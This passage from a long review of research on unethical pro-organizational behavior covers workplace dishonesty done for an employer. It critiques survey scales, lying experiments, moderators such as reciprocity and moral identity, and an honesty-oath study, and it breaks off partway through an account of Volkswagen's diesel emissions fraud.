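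Wang and colleagues list many studies whose researchers deleted that same item, about recommending an incompetent colleague to another employer, because it didn't fit local business practice. Studies that supposedly share one scale have therefore used somewhat different versions of it. Wang and colleagues also describe kinds of UPB that the six items leave out, such as cheating to get through an external inspection and speaking ill of competitors. The scale is therefore poorly suited to answering important questions such as whether loyal employees are more willing to deceive inspectors.

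*Good intentions, bad behavior* (Mo, Lupoli and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research on wrongdoing meant to help others at work and suggests better definitions, measures and methods. Its coauthors include Umphress, who helped to introduce the concept of unethical pro-organizational behavior.

One alternative is to give people a situation and make them choose. *Understanding the Paradox of Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* presents a measure with seven vignettes. Its developers tested them on 145 employees and 39 experts, mainly to check whether each one made readers feel torn between loyalty to the organization and doing the right thing. That is an advantage over the six-item scale, which a person can complete without feeling any conflict. In a later study of 977 employees, identification with the organization helped predict their choices, as did moral disengagement, ethical leadership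 and perceived support from the organization. The vignettes still record what people say they would do, but respondents have to choose between loyalty and ethics when they answer.

Better questions alone wouldn't show when identification becomes excessive. Researchers have rarely looked for a threshold, and an ordinary correlation can't reveal one because it only measures how closely the data fit a straight line. Suppose identification makes no difference for nine in ten employees, but the most identified tenth score about 1.1 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher on UPB than everyone else, which is a large gap. If identification scores follow a bell curve, the correlation will be about 0.19. It could also be 0.19 in a company where every small increase in identification brings a small increase in UPB.

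The two companies would need different remedies. The company with the threshold should worry about the few people who have little life outside work, and it could safely encourage ordinary loyalty. The other would see slightly more unethical behavior whenever it made anyone more loyal. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a measure of overidentification itself and large samples with many very high scorers. They would then have to test whether the link becomes stronger above a certain level.

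### Experiments in which people could lie

A few researchers have observed what people do when a lie would help their group. To learn how loyal people act when they are too tired to control their impulses, one team in Germany surveyed 1,269 employees and then ran a cheating experiment. The team hypothesized that a strongly identified employee's first impulse is to help the organization, while a detached employee's is to tell the truth. Tiredness should then make strongly identified employees less honest and detached employees more honest.

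In the survey, employees who felt drained were slightly more willing to engage in UPB than those who felt fresh if they identified strongly with their organization, and slightly less willing if they identified weakly. The pattern fits the theory, but it accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in UPB. The survey also couldn't show whether feeling drained caused these differences.

For the experiment, the researchers recruited 75 students at a private German university and analyzed the results of 71, after excluding four who had become suspicious or guessed the purpose. The students thought they were representing their university in a comparison with two others. Each sat alone at a computer and saw 15 grids of numbers for 15 seconds apiece. They had to find two numbers in each grid that added up to exactly 10 and report whether they had found them, without having to say which ones.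 Seven of the grids had no solution, so the researchers could count false claims.

Before this, everyone spent five minutes crossing out every letter "e" on a page of a statistics textbook. A random half then did the same with a second page. The other half had to skip any "e" near certain other vowels, so they had to resist the habit they had just formed. The researchers expected this to use up their self-control.

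Of the 71 students, 31 (44 percent) never made a false claim. In the part of the statistical model that estimates the number of lies, the tiring task multiplied the expected number by about 2.8 among students who identified strongly with the university and cut it by almost three quarters among those who identified weakly. These figures are very imprecise because there were so few students, and a rough 95 percent interval for the 2.8 runs from 1.5 to 5.3.

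The students received course credit or a flat payment of five euros, so they couldn't earn more by lying. This makes the experiment a better test of loyalty than a questionnaire. But some may have lied to avoid feeling stupid, and others, with only 15 seconds per grid, may have mistakenly believed they had found a pair. The researchers could have tested for this by telling another group that their scores would not affect the university's standing. If students who identified with the university made just as many false claims in that group, loyalty wouldn't explain them. The researchers also measured identification but didn't manipulate it, so the experiment can't show that identification made anyone lie.

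A larger problem is that ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a resource people can use up, is itself in doubt. Many early experiments seemed to support it, but in 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues reported that 23 laboratories had tried to reproduce the effect with a computerized letter "e" task and had together found almost none. Defenders of the theory dispute what that result means. If the effect is very small or doesn't exist, a striking interaction in a sample of 71 is more likely to be a fluke, and the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The survey result depends less on the theory, because it concerns how tired people feel, but it is very small.

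Much larger experiments at the Norwegian School of Economics dealt more directly with self-interest. Martuza, Sjåstad and colleagues (2025), in *Intergroup Bias in Selfish and Other Benefitting Dishonesty*, gave Democrats and Republicans in the United States chances to lie for money. Participants guessed the outcome of a die roll, then reported whether they had guessed correctly. Honest participants should report a correct guess about one time in six, so a higher rate in any group means that some of its members lied, though it doesn't show which ones.

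In the first experiment, 1,177 participants could increase their own earnings at the expense of someone from their own party or the other one. They cheated members of both parties at similar rates. In the second, 1,710 participants had nothing to gain, but a lie could double another person's earnings. They lied 9 percentage points more often for a member of their own party than for a member of the other. A third experiment with 2,341 people combined the two designs and reproduced the main results.

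*We lie for those who are like us* (Kragh, 2025) reports three experiments, with 5,230 Americans in total, in which neither the researchers nor the other participants could find out who had lied. A participant who lied for a stranger from the same party therefore couldn't expect money, thanks or a better reputation. This is good evidence that people will lie for their group without material benefit to themselves, which is hard to explain if UPB is purely self-interested.

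It is weaker evidence about employees, because a political party is not an employer and the lie helped one fellow voter rather than the whole party. Participants also took money from an experiment, whereas the pump engineer would be deceiving a customer who depends on her answer. The experiments compared people's own group with a rival one. They don't show whether people who identify strongly with a party lie for it more than people who identify weakly, which is the comparison behind the 0.19.

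Other experiments suggest limits to the effect. In three preregistered studies with 782 people, reported in *Dishonest collaboration in an intergroup context*, van Lent, Verwijmeren and Bijlstra had pairs take turns reporting die rolls. People were about as dishonest with a partner from their own group as with an outsider. Both partners usually earn money from a lie in such tasks, so the result resembles Martuza and colleagues' first experiment, where people's own earnings were at stake and group membership made little difference. In an experiment described in Aarhus University's *Punishing the whole group not just the individual*, people working in groups were no more dishonest than people working alone, probably because group members couldn't communicate. The risk of a group penalty reduced cheating more than the risk of an individual penalty. If that carries over to companies, loyalty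 could make employees more careful when they think the company might get caught.

In Kragh's article, Martuza infers from the political experiments that compliance programs may miss a team that conceals a delay to protect its reputation, because they mostly try to deter people from cheating for themselves. Martuza suggests that companies could strengthen employees' loyalty to the organization as a whole. At the pump company, this might stop the sales team from hiding bad news from head office. But it wouldn't help the customer who asks about the seal, and it could make an honest answer less likely if identification does lead to UPB.

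## Which conditions strengthen or weaken the link

In two field studies, Umphress and colleagues (2010) found that organizational identification was associated with more UPB only among employees who also believed strongly in reciprocity, or repaying good treatment with good treatment. They had expected employees who identified more with their organization to be more willing to engage in UPB, but concluded that "strong organizational identification alone does not predict unethical behavior" (quoted in Payne).

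Believing in a company's mission didn't seem to be enough to lead employees to cut corners for it, which surprised the researchers, according to BYU News. They had suggested, for example, that a community activist might cut corners to help a manufacturer that prides itself on its social programs, where she works. She would be more likely to do so if she also thought that the company had treated her well and that she ought to do something for it in return.

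### How to read an interaction

Statisticians call a moderator's effect on a link an interaction. Suppose the pump company surveys 400 employees and sorts them into four groups of 100 by whether they score high or low on identification and on belief in reciprocity. These are invented average scores on the seven-point UPB scale.

| | Weak identification | Strong identification | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
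| Weak belief in reciprocity | 2.5 | 2.2 | −0.3 |
| Strong belief in reciprocity | 2.4 | 2.9 | +0.5 |
| Everyone | 2.45 | 2.55 | +0.1 |

If the company ignores reciprocity, it sees only the bottom row, where the strongly identified half scores 0.1 points higher. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, chance will often produce a gap that size, so the company would conclude that identification alone doesn't predict UPB. The interaction is the difference between the first two differences, 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 0.2, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce an interaction of 0.8.

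Researchers usually keep the full range of scores instead of splitting people into groups. They fit an equation such as UPB = a + b × identification + c × reciprocity + d × (identification × reciprocity), in which one extra point of identification goes with b + d × reciprocity extra points of UPB. If d is positive, this slope gets steeper as belief in reciprocity gets stronger.

Interactions are harder to detect than simple differences. In the example, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the 0.1 in the bottom row, so the company would need to survey four times as many employees to measure it equally precisely. A survey that finds no interaction may have been too small to detect one.

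The average correlation of 0.19 that Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi found between identification alone and UPB could be consistent with Umphress and colleagues' results. If identification has no effect on people with a weak belief in reciprocity but increases UPB among the rest, the average correlation would be positive but small. A meta-analysis of thousands of people could detect a correlation that a single survey might miss.

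It is less clear why reciprocity matters. Umphress and colleagues suggest that these employees may expect a future reward from the organization, while Bingham's explanation in BYU News is closer to repaying a debt. These motives should lead to different behavior. If the pump engineer keeps quiet about the seal because she hopes for a promotion, she has a reason to make sure the sales director hears how she saved the order, but she has no such reason if she is repaying past kindness.

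### Moral identity

People with a strong moral identity consider being moral central to who they are. This could make them less willing to lie, whatever the reason. It could also weaken the effect of loyalty on their willingness to lie, and only then would moral identity be a moderator.

In *A contingency perspective of pro-organizational motives, unethical pro-organizational behavior*, Cheng and colleagues surveyed 218 salespeople and found signs that a stronger moral identity goes with less unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB) and a weaker link between concern for the company and UPB. Among salespeople with average concern for the company, each extra point of moral identity on a five-point scale went with about 0.32 points less UPB. Each extra point of concern went with 0.29 points more UPB among salespeople with a weak moral identity (one standard deviation below average), and 0.15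 points more among those with a strong one (one standard deviation above). The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 0.04 to 0.23, so the difference could be quite small.

Salespeople who cared more about the company also gave it more legitimate help, such as defending it against criticism. Unlike the link with misleading customers, this link was stronger among salespeople with a strong moral identity (a slope of 0.30) than among those with a weak one (0.17). Moral people who care about their company may find better ways to help it. Still, the slope for misleading customers was 0.15 among salespeople with a strong moral identity, so even in this group, those who cared more about the company were somewhat more willing to mislead customers.

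Cheng and colleagues measured concern for the company rather than identification. Payne measured identification itself in a survey of 281 civil engineers in the United States and found no sign that moral identity changed its effect on UPB. Identification had almost no correlation with UPB (−0.04, with a rough 95 percent interval from −0.16 to 0.08). The engineers' UPB scores averaged only 1.8 out of 7, but they varied enough to show a correlation of 0.59 with moral disengagement. Payne considers the results consistent with Umphress and colleagues' conclusion that identification alone is not enough to lead to UPB. That may be right, but the survey didn't cover reciprocity, so it can't show whether identification mattered more for engineers who believed in it.

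There is better evidence that moral identity weakens the effect of other motives for UPB. In their three studies in China and the United States, Chen and colleagues found that the effects of collectivist values depended on the strength of people's moral identity. Payne also cites 2019 research by Wang and others, in which a strong moral identity weakened the link between UPB and a good exchange relationship with the employer. They thought that such people paid more attention to the interests of outsiders, such as customers, and were less willing to sacrifice those interests for whatever the employer might give in return.

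### Psychological entitlement

Psychological entitlement is a fairly stable belief that one should be treated well whether or not one deserves it. *Investigating When and Why Psychological Entitlement Predicts Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* argues that entitled employees want to look like high performers and don't much mind how they do it. If they also identify with the organization, they see its success as their own, and wrongdoing on its behalf becomes more attractive.

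The researchers first surveyed 252 employees of a textile manufacturer in Zhejiang, China, measuring entitlement two weeks before identification and UPB. Entitlement correlated with UPB at 0.74, high enough that they ran further tests to check that the two questionnaires weren't measuring the same thing. Entitlement predicted UPB more strongly among employees who identified strongly with the company (slope of 0.63) than among those who identified weakly (0.33).

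Because the interaction is symmetric, identification was also more strongly linked to UPB among employees who felt more entitled. On its own, identification correlated with UPB at 0.28, but this link was no longer significant after controlling for entitlement, relationships with supervisors and several other variables.

A second survey, of 230 working adults in the United Kingdom, gave much weaker support. Entitlement correlated with UPB at only 0.26. Identification didn't change the direct link between entitlement and UPB, or the link between striving for status and UPB. It seemed to strengthen the link between moral disengagement and UPB, but that result fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Entitlement is probably related to UPB, but it is uncertain whether identification strengthens that relationship.

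If it does, the employee most likely to mislead a customer may be one who feels that the company's success is her own and that she deserves more credit for it. This would fit Steele and colleagues' findings about self-interest.

### Identification with a profession

A profession might compete with an employer for a person's loyalty. A civil engineer in the United States, for example, generally needs a degree, at least four years of supervised experience and passing grades in competency exams to get a license. An engineer who identifies more with her profession than with her company might refuse to hide a defect even if the company wanted her to.

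Payne also tested identification with the profession. It correlated with UPB at 0.002, so the engineers who felt most attached to engineering were no less willing to do wrong for their employer. Professional identification also didn't clearly weaken the effect of identification with the organization. The estimate was in the predicted direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance. The two kinds of identification correlated at 0.52, so engineers who identified with their profession tended to identify with their firm as well. Perhaps it is easy to identify with both in a civil engineering firm, while an engineer in a sales department might feel more tension between them.

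Hekman, Bigley and colleagues studied whether physicians who felt supported by their organization repaid it with better work (*Combined Effects of Organizational and Professional Identification on the Reciprocity Dynamic*). The link between support and performance was strongest among physicians who identified strongly with the organization and weakly with the profession, and weakest among those with the opposite pattern. A strong professional identity may therefore reduce the urge to repay an employer, the urge that seemed to matter in Umphress and colleagues' studies. But Hekman and colleagues measured performance, not wrongdoing, and a physician who feels less indebted to a hospital might refuse an extra shift and still mislead a patient to protect its reputation.

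### Leaders

Researchers have mostly studied whether a leadership style raises or lowers UPB, not whether it changes the effect of identification on UPB. The two questions overlap because leaders can increase identification. The usual example is transformational leaders, who inspire their staff with a vision and pay attention to them individually. In Luan and colleagues' meta-analysis, employees with more transformational leaders reported more UPB. Payne cites a 2014 study by Effelsberg and others, who concluded that such leaders may increase UPB by strengthening employees' identification with the company. In the Zhejiang survey, transformational leadership correlated with UPB at 0.30, but, like identification, it had no significant link to UPB once the researchers controlled for the other variables.

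Luan and colleagues found that ethical leadership is linked to UPB in two opposing ways. Employees of ethical leaders tend to have better working relationships with them, which are associated with more UPB. These employees also disengage less from their moral standards, which is associated with less UPB.

Suppose the sales director at the pump company is fair to the staff and honest with customers. The director's honesty makes it harder for the engineer to tell herself that everyone in sales leaves things out. But she also wants to repay the director's fairness, and saving an order is an obvious way to do it.

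The two routes can offset each other. In an invented example, a one-unit increase in ethical leadership improves the relationship by 0.50 units, and each unit of improvement raises UPB by 0.20, so this route adds 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 to UPB. The same increase lowers moral disengagement by 0.30 units, and each unit of disengagement raises UPB by 0.50, so this route subtracts 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. The total effect is −0.05. Researchers who measured only ethical leadership and UPB could conclude that ethical leadership hardly matters, even though it affects UPB through both routes.

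Wang and Li (2019), in *Moral Leadership and Unethical Pro-organizational Behavior*, found a similar pattern in surveys of 161 MBA students and 205 employees in China. Moral leadership was associated with stronger identification with the supervisor, which predicted more UPB, but also with a greater readiness to take responsibility, which predicted less. The finding on identification suggests that people can do wrong out of attachment to a good person as well as to an organization.

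Neither analysis shows that good relationships cause UPB. A salesperson who wins orders by misleading customers may get on well with her boss because she brings in money, particularly if the boss doesn't know how she does it. It is also odd that an employee would deceive customers as a favor to a leader she knows to be honest, but she might if the leader praises every order and never asks how it was won. In that case, the leader could address the problem by asking.

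Luan and colleagues found the reverse for abusive and authoritarian leaders. Employees of such leaders disengage more from their moral standards, which goes with more UPB, but they also have worse relationships with the leader, which makes them less inclined to do wrong for the organization. The first effect may be stronger. In *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees’ Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour*, Harun and Taib (2026) pooled 20 results from 12 studies with 6,892 people and found a moderate positive link between UPB and unethical leadership, which included abusive, authoritarian and exploitative styles. Results varied widely between studies. One check pointed to publication bias (disappointing results being left unpublished), while another gave no reason to adjust the estimate. Some of the link may also come from employees copying their leaders.

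### The team, the threat of exclusion and national culture

The textile workers in Zhejiang belonged to 24 teams, and differences between teams accounted for 63 percent of the variation in their UPB scores. In Dadaboyev and colleagues' meta-analysis, identification and UPB shared only 3.5 percent of their variance. The figures aren't strictly comparable, and 63 percent from a single company may be unusual, but they suggest that a worker's team can predict UPB far better than her loyalty does. Members of a team share a supervisor, habits and often the same kind of work, and the survey couldn't show which of these explained the differences between teams.

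People may engage in unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB) because they fear losing their place in the group. According to *Investigating When and Why Psychological Entitlement Predicts Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, Thau and others found in 2015 that employees who saw a risk of exclusion from their workgroup did more unethical things for its benefit if they had a strong need to belong. 张 similarly found that ostracized employees engaged in more UPB, but the employees in Thau's study only had to see a risk of exclusion. A new salesperson who isn't sure that her colleagues accept her might therefore be more willing to mislead a customer than a veteran who is secure in her position. Questionnaires about identification might not detect this motive, because wanting to belong to a group is different from already feeling part of it.

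Pressure can also come from outside. Chen, Chen and Sheldon found that perceived competition strengthened the indirect link between identification and UPB. In practice, several of these conditions are usually present at once. In *Impact of Individual and Situational Factors on Employees' Unethical Pro‐Organizational Behavior*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 550 responses from seven Chinese food companies and an online research platform to look for combinations of conditions that tend to produce UPB. The five conditions were identification, transformational leadership, high performance expectations, a caring ethical climate and Machiavellianism (a willingness to use any means to get what one wants). No single condition was essential, and different combinations led to UPB, so it could be a serious problem in a company even if few employees identified with the company.

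Li, Wang and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which the link between identification and UPB varied with national culture. It used Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, including individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power). They suggest that people in individualist cultures may give their own moral judgment more weight than loyalty to the organization. This fits Chen and colleagues' findings on collectivist values.

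Comparing countries is difficult, however. *Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior Across the Cultures* (Mishra, Sharma and Verma, 2024) covers 91 articles and 36,664 people but only 16 countries. Countries that differ in individualism usually also differ in wealth, law and much else, and these differences are hard to separate with so few countries. In the two surveys on entitlement, its correlation with UPB was 0.74 in China and 0.26 in the United Kingdom. This difference could reflect culture, but it could also reflect sampling, because the Chinese respondents all worked for one manufacturer, while the British ones came from an online panel and had no employer in common. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

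### Advice based on correlations

Articles on UPB often end with advice to managers, much of it based on correlations like these. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell advise companies to keep encouraging identification and reciprocity, which motivate people, but to reward only ethical behavior. Cheng and colleagues recommend hiring people with a strong moral identity and strengthening it through ethics training. The researchers who studied entitlement suggest measuring it in applicants and tracking individual performance in detail, so that people are less able to overrate themselves.

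These recommendations need different kinds of evidence. A company can use moral identity in hiring if a test of it predicts behavior, even if moral identity is not the cause. But applicants can guess the right answers. One item in Cheng and colleagues' questionnaire asks whether being a person with certain moral traits would make the respondent feel good, and most applicants would say yes. Training works only if it can change moral identity and that change reduces UPB, and a correlation does not establish either. Detailed performance tracking could even do harm at a company like the pump manufacturer, because a salesperson who knows that her director will review every lost order has another reason to keep quiet about the seal.

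Payne proposes training in which employees discuss realistic dilemmas and learn to recognize their own excuses. Payne also describes an onboarding video about employees who went over their bosses' heads to stop the company from doing something unethical. At the end, recruits learned that all of those employees had later become senior leaders. This seems a sensible way to show that the company means what it says about ethics. But Payne acknowledges that such recommendations have little empirical support and calls for experiments to test them.

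### An experiment with an honesty oath

In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2021) tested one remedy, a solemn oath to tell the truth, in an experiment with 130 students from a leading French business school. Before the experiment began, they offered the oath to 63 of the students, making clear that signing was voluntary and wouldn't affect their pay. All 63 signed. The other 67 weren't offered the oath.

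Each student then played a game in which they saw the result of a computerized die roll and sent a partner a message about it. The partner, who didn't know how much money was at stake, tried to choose the number on the die. If the partner got it right, both earned 6 euros. If not, the payments depended on the version of the game. In one version, the student earned 6.30 euros and the partner 4.50, so a successful lie helped the student slightly and hurt the partner. In the other, both earned 9 euros. Every student played both versions, and the instructions called a false message a lie.

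Without the oath, 33 percent of students told the harmful lie and 79 percent told the mutually beneficial one. Jacquemet and colleagues report that the oath reduced harmful lies by 70 percent, although their overall figures imply a fall closer to 60 percent. The share of students who told the mutually beneficial lie fell by only 14 percent, to about 68 percent, and the change was not statistically significant.

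The oath may still have had some effect on mutually beneficial lies, since with so few students the results are compatible with anything from a slight increase to a fall of about 26 percentage points. After adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender and test scores, the researchers found that the oath reduced both kinds of lie. In an earlier experiment with students from other fields, the oath cut mutually beneficial lies from 60 percent to about 37 percent. Jacquemet and colleagues speculate that business students may resist the oath more because their education emphasizes win-win outcomes. Students who lied after signing seemed to mind, since they reported being less happy than those who signed and told the truth, even when the lie helped both players.

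UPB could resemble either kind of lie. The pump engineer's silence hurts the customer, just as the harmful lie hurt the partner, so an oath might well make her more honest. But she may be thinking mainly of her company, in which case she would see everyone she cares about as gaining. The experiment had no employer and no outside victim, so it can't show which comparison would matter more to her. The students also signed just before they played, whereas an engineer who signs an oath on her first day at work may not face a question about a faulty seal until years later.

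## What happens after the first breach

Suppose the customer buys the pumps, and a few months later one leaks badly enough to make the local news. Over dinner, the sales engineer's brother asks her whether the company knew about the seal, and she has to answer. She may feel proud of the order, ashamed of it, or both. Next week another customer will ask her about reliability, and a new colleague will hear her answer.

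### Explaining it to outsiders

Employees who identify strongly with their organization seem to defend it slightly more when someone accuses it of wrongdoing. Ploeger and Bisel (2013), in *The Role of Identification in Giving Sense to Unethical Organizational Behavior*, asked 318 full-time workers, nearly all in the United States, to imagine that their own employer faced a class action lawsuit for gender discrimination. About half, chosen at random, read that the employer had been found guilty, and the rest read that its guilt was still uncertain. Participants then wrote what they would say to a family member who asked what they thought of the accusations.

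Coders counted the defenses in each answer, including praise for the organization, refusals to discuss the matter, denials, doubts about the accusation and attempts to play it down. One refusal was "I am not at liberty to comment. Now, go have another beer." An answer that readily admitted guilt scored zero. Participants then rated how strongly they had felt while answering and completed Mael and Ashforth's six identification items.

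Identification accounted for 2 percent of the variation in the number of defenses and 5 percent of the variation in how strongly people felt. Uncertainty about the employer's guilt made more difference to what they wrote, with an average of 1.72 defenses when guilt was uncertain and 1.04 when it was certain. People were randomly assigned to the two versions, so this is good evidence that doubt makes it easier to defend an employer. The pump engineer will probably find it easier to defend her company while its lawyers are still disputing the cause of the leak.

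The result for identification is weaker evidence because participants answered the identification questions last. Someone who had just written three sentences praising her company may have rated her attachment to it more highly. A defense can also be honest. Someone who had never seen discrimination at work and wanted to wait for the facts would have scored points for saying so, though that isn't UPB. Ploeger and Bisel worry that organizations learn less from their mistakes if loyal members explain them away. That is plausible, but their study didn't test it, since they measured only what people wrote.

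### Pride, guilt and entitlement

Unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB) tends to correlate with both positive and negative emotions. Zou, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Emotional and Subsequent Behavioral Responses After Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, pooled 34 articles on UPB and emotion. Li and colleagues' meta-analysis found no clear link between UPB and positive work attitudes. It also covered negative attitudes and workplace behavior.

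| | Correlation with UPB | 95 percent interval | Meta-analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pride | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.36 | Zou and colleagues |
| Guilt | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.40 | Zou and colleagues |
| Shame | 0.34 | 0.19 to 0.47 | Zou and colleagues |
| Anxiety | 0.31 | 0.23 to 0.38 | Zou and colleagues |
| Psychological entitlement | 0.34 | 0.26 to 0.41 | Zou and colleagues |
| Emotional exhaustion | −0.09 | −0.45 to 0.30 | Zou and colleagues |
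| Negative work attitudes, such as burnout | 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.38 | Li and colleagues |
| Organizational citizenship behavior | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.37 | Li and colleagues |
| Workplace deviance | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | Li and colleagues |
| Work performance | 0.13 | −0.05 to 0.29 | Li and colleagues |

Some of these feelings may come before the act. Anxious employees may turn to UPB to cope with pressure, and researchers who surveyed textile workers in Zhejiang treated entitlement as a cause of UPB, not a result. People also know they are expected to feel guilty after deceiving a customer, so the reported figure for guilt may be too high.

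There is also a mistake in the sample sizes. Zou and colleagues report 83,810 participants in total, but they also say that their 49 samples had at most 674 people each, which allows for no more than about 33,000. This makes the intervals less trustworthy than the averages, which are probably not far off because the statistical method gives large and small samples fairly similar weight when results vary as much as these did.

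Whether people feel more pride or shame afterward may depend on the workplace. Zou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and others in which UPB was associated with more pride where the ethical climate was weak and more shame where it was strong. The pump engineer might feel proud of what she told the customer if she worked in a sales department with a weak ethical climate, but ashamed of the same statement in a department with a strong one.

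Zou and colleagues then looked at how these feelings relate to later conduct, and sorted the results into five patterns:

- moral cleansing, in which guilt or shame leads people to behave better (0.30)
- a slippery slope, in which negative feelings go with worse behavior (0.23)
- moral licensing, in which pride or entitlement goes with worse behavior (0.24)
- a "conscientiousness effect," in which pride or entitlement goes with better behavior (0.32)
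- rationalizing, in which feelings of either kind go with moral disengagement (0.33).

The first four averages are hard to interpret because each pattern is defined by the direction of the result. If guilty employees help their colleagues more, that counts as cleansing, and if they help less, it counts as a slippery slope. Results sorted this way will support both patterns even if guilt makes no difference on average. The figures may indicate how strong each pattern is in the studies where it appeared, but they don't establish that all five happen, that good behavior slightly outweighs bad, or which pattern a manager should expect.

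Li and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging all the results for each kind of conduct. They found that people who engage in more UPB also do more voluntary good at work (citizenship behavior) and more often break the organization's rules or harm it (deviance). Emotions explained little of this. Positive emotions accounted for only about 0.03 of the 0.23 correlation between UPB and citizenship behavior, and neither positive nor negative emotions accounted for a significant part of the link with deviance. Li and colleagues nevertheless say in their discussion that positive emotions drive deviance, which their own estimate of 0.01 doesn't support.

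The deviance category also included deceiving customers and unethical behavior in general, so some of the 0.23 may only reflect the same behavior being counted in both measures.

### Repair and repetition

Yan, Okimoto and Solnet (2024), in *Recovery and Recidivism*, tested whether the same act can lead people both to make amends and to do it again. They suggest that people make amends because they keep something like a moral bank account. An employee who deceives a customer feels overdrawn and does some good to restore the balance. They attribute repetition to moral disengagement after the act, which gives her an excuse to deceive the next customer.

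In one study, 196 people in customer-facing jobs imagined they were sales managers at a software company. The company had mixed up its premium and basic antivirus programs and couldn't easily tell them apart. Participants chose a label, a price and an advertising slogan for the whole stock, and scored a point of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB) each time they chose the premium option. More than half (109) did so at least once. Those with higher scores felt they had lost more moral credit, and they made more excuses.

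Yan and colleagues present this as a causal test, but participants chose for themselves whether to deceive anyone. Although the choice came before the excuses, people who easily excuse deception may have been more likely to choose the premium label.

The other study followed 253 customer-facing employees for a month. They first described a recent occasion when they had helped their organization at a customer's expense. They then reported how often they had done such things in the past month, how much moral credit they felt they had lost, and how much they excused their actions. At the end of the month, they reported how often they had since gone out of their way to help customers and how often they had engaged in UPB.

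Both paths, one to repair and one to repetition, appeared in the data. Each extra point of UPB in the first survey was associated with 0.21 more points of lost credit, and each point of lost credit with 0.10 more points of help for customers, so the path to repair is 0.21 × 0.10, or about 0.02 (interval 0.003 to 0.071). The path to repetition through excuses is 0.37 × 0.27, or about 0.10 (interval 0.011 to 0.214). Repetition looks like the stronger tendency, but the difference could be due to chance, and both intervals only just exclude zero.

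Employees who made more excuses also increased their UPB more between the two surveys. This is better evidence than most surveys of moral disengagement provide, but Yan and colleagues measured the excuses only once, so they couldn't check whether excuses grew along with the behavior.

The repair was also limited, because employees gave extra help to customers in general, not necessarily to the ones they had misled. A pump engineer who starts answering customers' calls at weekends may feel better about herself, but her customers still know no more about the seal. Remorse also didn't seem to stop people from doing it again. If anything, employees who felt they had lost more credit later reported slightly more UPB, although this result fell just short of statistical significance.

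Neither study measured identification, so nobody can tell from these results which path strongly identified employees are more likely to take.

People may also repeat an act because stopping would expose it. Once the engineer has kept quiet about the seal with one customer, a frank answer to the next might get back to the first, who would ask why nobody mentioned it earlier. Each time she keeps quiet, she adds another customer who could complain. The wish not to be caught is enough to keep her going, without a new excuse or lower moral standards, and a questionnaire about guilt and excuses could easily miss that motive.

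### How others pick it up

Managers who are more willing to engage in UPB tend to have subordinates who are more willing too. Zhang, He and Sun (2018), in *The Contagion of Unethical Pro-organizational Behavior*, surveyed managers at companies in the Chinese provinces of Guangdong and Guangxi about their own UPB, then their direct subordinates four weeks later. In the 227 cases with complete data, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.23. Different people answered the two surveys, so a habit of agreeing with every statement can't explain the correlation.

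The link between a manager's UPB and an employee's depended on how strongly the employee identified with the manager and on the employee's moral identity. Among employees who identified strongly with their manager, each extra point of the manager's UPB was associated with 0.39 points more of their own. Among those who identified weakly, there was practically no link (−0.03). The increase was 0.32 points among employees with a weak moral identity, and there was no link among those with a strong one. Attachment to a manager therefore seems to matter mainly when the manager is willing to do wrong, which makes sense if employees learn what is acceptable from someone they admire.

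"Contagion" is a strong word for this, however. Zhang and colleagues measured each person's UPB only once, so they couldn't see anyone change. They acknowledge that subordinates might influence managers, or that an unethical culture might influence both. They also asked managers what they would be willing to do, but a private answer to a questionnaire can't influence employees, who would have to see or hear something. The survey didn't establish whether they had.

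Colleagues who see the breach won't all react the same way. Zou and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Tang and others in which some observers admired the person responsible and became more likely to help them. Others felt disgust and might avoid the person or report the behavior.

In a 2003 theoretical article, *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations*, Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand argued that three mutually reinforcing processes explain how a corrupt practice can last for decades, which copying alone does not explain. Institutionalization builds the practice into the organization's routines, so that people repeat it without deciding to. Rationalization supplies shared excuses, and socialization teaches newcomers to accept the practice, often by starting them on something minor.

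At the pump company, someone might write a sales script that answers questions about reliability by describing the warranty. The engineer who first avoided the subject could retire, and her successor would read the script without ever deciding to hide anything. This might also be why wrongdoing continues after staff change. But Ashforth and Anand were building a theory, and a month-long survey is too short to test it.

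### Volkswagen's diesel fraud

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows what can follow a first breach over almost ten years. In 2017, the company pleaded guilty to three felonies in the United States. It had agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty over about 590,000 diesel vehicles, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. In its plea agreement, Volkswagen accepted that an attached statement of facts was true and that it was legally responsible for what its employees had done. The Justice Department's *Second Superseding Indictment* of six Volkswagen managers and employees gives more detail about individuals, but it contains allegations, not admissions.

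According to the indictment, Volkswagen engineers were designing a new diesel engine for the American market in 2006 when they realized that it couldn't both meet the stricter limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. They developed software that detected the standard driving pattern of an official emissions test. The car kept within the limits during a test, but on the road the software made the emissions controls much less effective, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. An engineer who had worked for Volkswagen since 1983 later pleaded guilty and admitted using the software while working on the engine.

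The people involved used harmless-sounding names for the software, including "acoustic function" and "switch logic." Some employees raised concerns about it in 2006, and participants at a meeting in October 2007 openly disagreed about the project. The indictment alleges that the head of engine development nevertheless let the project continue, knowing that the cars could pass the tests only by cheating.

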